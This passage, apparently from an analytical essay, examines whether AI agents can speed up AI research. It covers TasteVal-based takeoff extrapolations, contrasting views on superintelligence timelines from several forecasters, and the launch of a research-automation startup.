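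The record of small gains matters much more for these models than the lack of inventions. Agents already produce small gains, and some of these gains save money at large companies, but it is uncertain whether agents will keep finding them. In the apple-picking model, agents' returns fall as they exhaust the improvements they can reach, while the simpler models assume that AI can replace human researchers at every task. METR's survey of public optimisation problems had found no clear acceleration by August 2026, but AI had not fully replaced human researchers on any of those problems.

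### What TasteVal does to the forecasts

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how their measurements would change two models of takeoff. One was the AI Futures Model, from the group behind AI 2027. In this model, once AI has fully automated coding, the speed of takeoff depends heavily on how fast "research taste" improves, meaning the ability to choose problems, design experiments and interpret results.

They measured general capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests. Since December 2025, a model's compute multiplier in TasteVal has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index. The parameters that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, had chosen in August implied a doubling every 8 points or so. Jaffe and Sherburn put in the faster rate and ran 10,000 simulations:

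| Forecast | With Kokotajlo's August parameters | With the TasteVal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed faster than the last | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". The extrapolations assume that the recent trend continues, that progress on single-chip tasks with quick scores carries over to frontier research, and that skills TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve equally fast. The measured rate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's original figure.

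The lack of inventions is another reason for doubt, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that the trend could slow if further progress needs deeper ideas. But companies may not yet be training models specifically for research taste, and a deliberate effort to do so could speed up the trend.

The second test used the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The paper estimates that each extra ECI point raises effective research effort by about 0.09 on a logarithmic scale, short of the 0.154 needed for self-sustaining progress, but it leaves out research taste. TasteVal's trend adds ln 2 / 4.6 ≈ 0.151 per point to the effective compute for experiments, which is enough to make progress self-sustaining over most of the range of assumptions the paper considers plausible.

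That result requires a laboratory in which AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If people still receive a third of the spending, the loop sustains itself only under the more favourable half of the assumptions. If experiments also take up more than about 30% of spending, it doesn't sustain itself at all. Whether there is an explosion could therefore depend on whether human researchers are still needed, even if agents are excellent at experiments.

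### Three positions

The AI Futures Project expects a fast takeoff without relying on a new paradigm. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) reported that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter. The forecasts had changed sharply by November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

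Their most important evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI had sped up the company's overall progress 1.7-fold. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
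| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Continuing the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Continuing the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Continuing the trend in how much faster employees say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems. The first two methods both depend on METR's estimate, and other analysts dispute how much of Anthropic's acceleration AI caused. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors. They also don't know why their earlier model was wrong.

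Byrnes disagrees with the AI Futures Project more about the route to superintelligence than about the danger. He thinks that language models will never reach it and that a new paradigm will. In a June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he says he regrets the word "plateau", because language models may keep improving at some things while staying bad at others that matter. He compares them to chess programs, which get stronger every year but will never take over the world. His 2025 essay estimated, with little confidence, that human-level AI was probably 5 to 25 years away. Several of his comparisons now look dated, since language models have made more progress in research than the essay suggested when it described them as a helpful tool, but they have not yet shown that they can find the kind of algorithm he has in mind.

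Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that either route will be abrupt. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they expect fast progress on narrow tasks with a clear score, such as making AI systems more efficient, but don't think this will lead to broad self-improvement. One of their reasons is that speeding up one part of a process leaves the rest as slow as before, a limit that also applied to AlphaEvolve's faster kernel. Even if AI made 90% of the work a hundred times faster, research as a whole would go only about nine times as fast.

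Kapoor and Narayanan expect some bottlenecks to appear only when AI has removed the current ones. For example, few people recognised the importance of good practice environments for reinforcement learning until these proved useful for training reasoning models. They describe their findings as tentative and don't claim to be certain that self-improvement requires open-ended research. Their co-authors disagree about whether the agents in the shadow evaluations lacked creativity or had become stuck on early conclusions. Getting stuck might be much easier to fix, using better software around the same model.

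| Position | Is a new paradigm needed for superintelligence? | What would current kinds of agents achieve? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | No | Probably the automation of AI research in 2027 |
| Byrnes | Yes | Help for the people who find it |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | They leave this open | Fast progress on tasks with clear scores |

The search record is compatible with all three positions in the table. It fits least well with the view that agents much like today's will soon invent a successor to deep learning on their own, which no one in the table holds in its pure form. A surprise invention by an agent would count most against Byrnes's prediction, while a long series of small gains that kept speeding up would count most against Kapoor and Narayanan's.

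### Discovery Loop

Discovery Loop, founded in August 2026 by Quoc Le, Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat and Oriol Vinyals, all formerly of Google, will test what automated search can do with far more money. Le worked on the 2016 architecture search, Swish and the Evolved Transformer. The company plans to automate the whole experimental cycle and run thousands of experiments in parallel. It will begin with machine learning and use the results to improve its own systems before moving on to other sciences.

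In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) announced on 2 December that Discovery Loop had raised $1.2 billion and had 43 staff. Its agents had already run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops" on its models, infrastructure and other problems. Dean also says the company is at least ten times as productive per person as others the team has seen, but doesn't explain how productivity was measured. According to *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026), the investors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.

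The number of loops doesn't show how large or how new the improvements were, and Discovery Loop has shared early results only with a small group of other firms. If the company spent all its money on training runs at $200,000 each, it could afford about 6,000 runs of human-lifetime size, far more than any published search has had. That would help test whether past searches found so little because their experiments were too small. The company's searches would still depend on a score, since it says its approach is for problems "with measurable outcomes".
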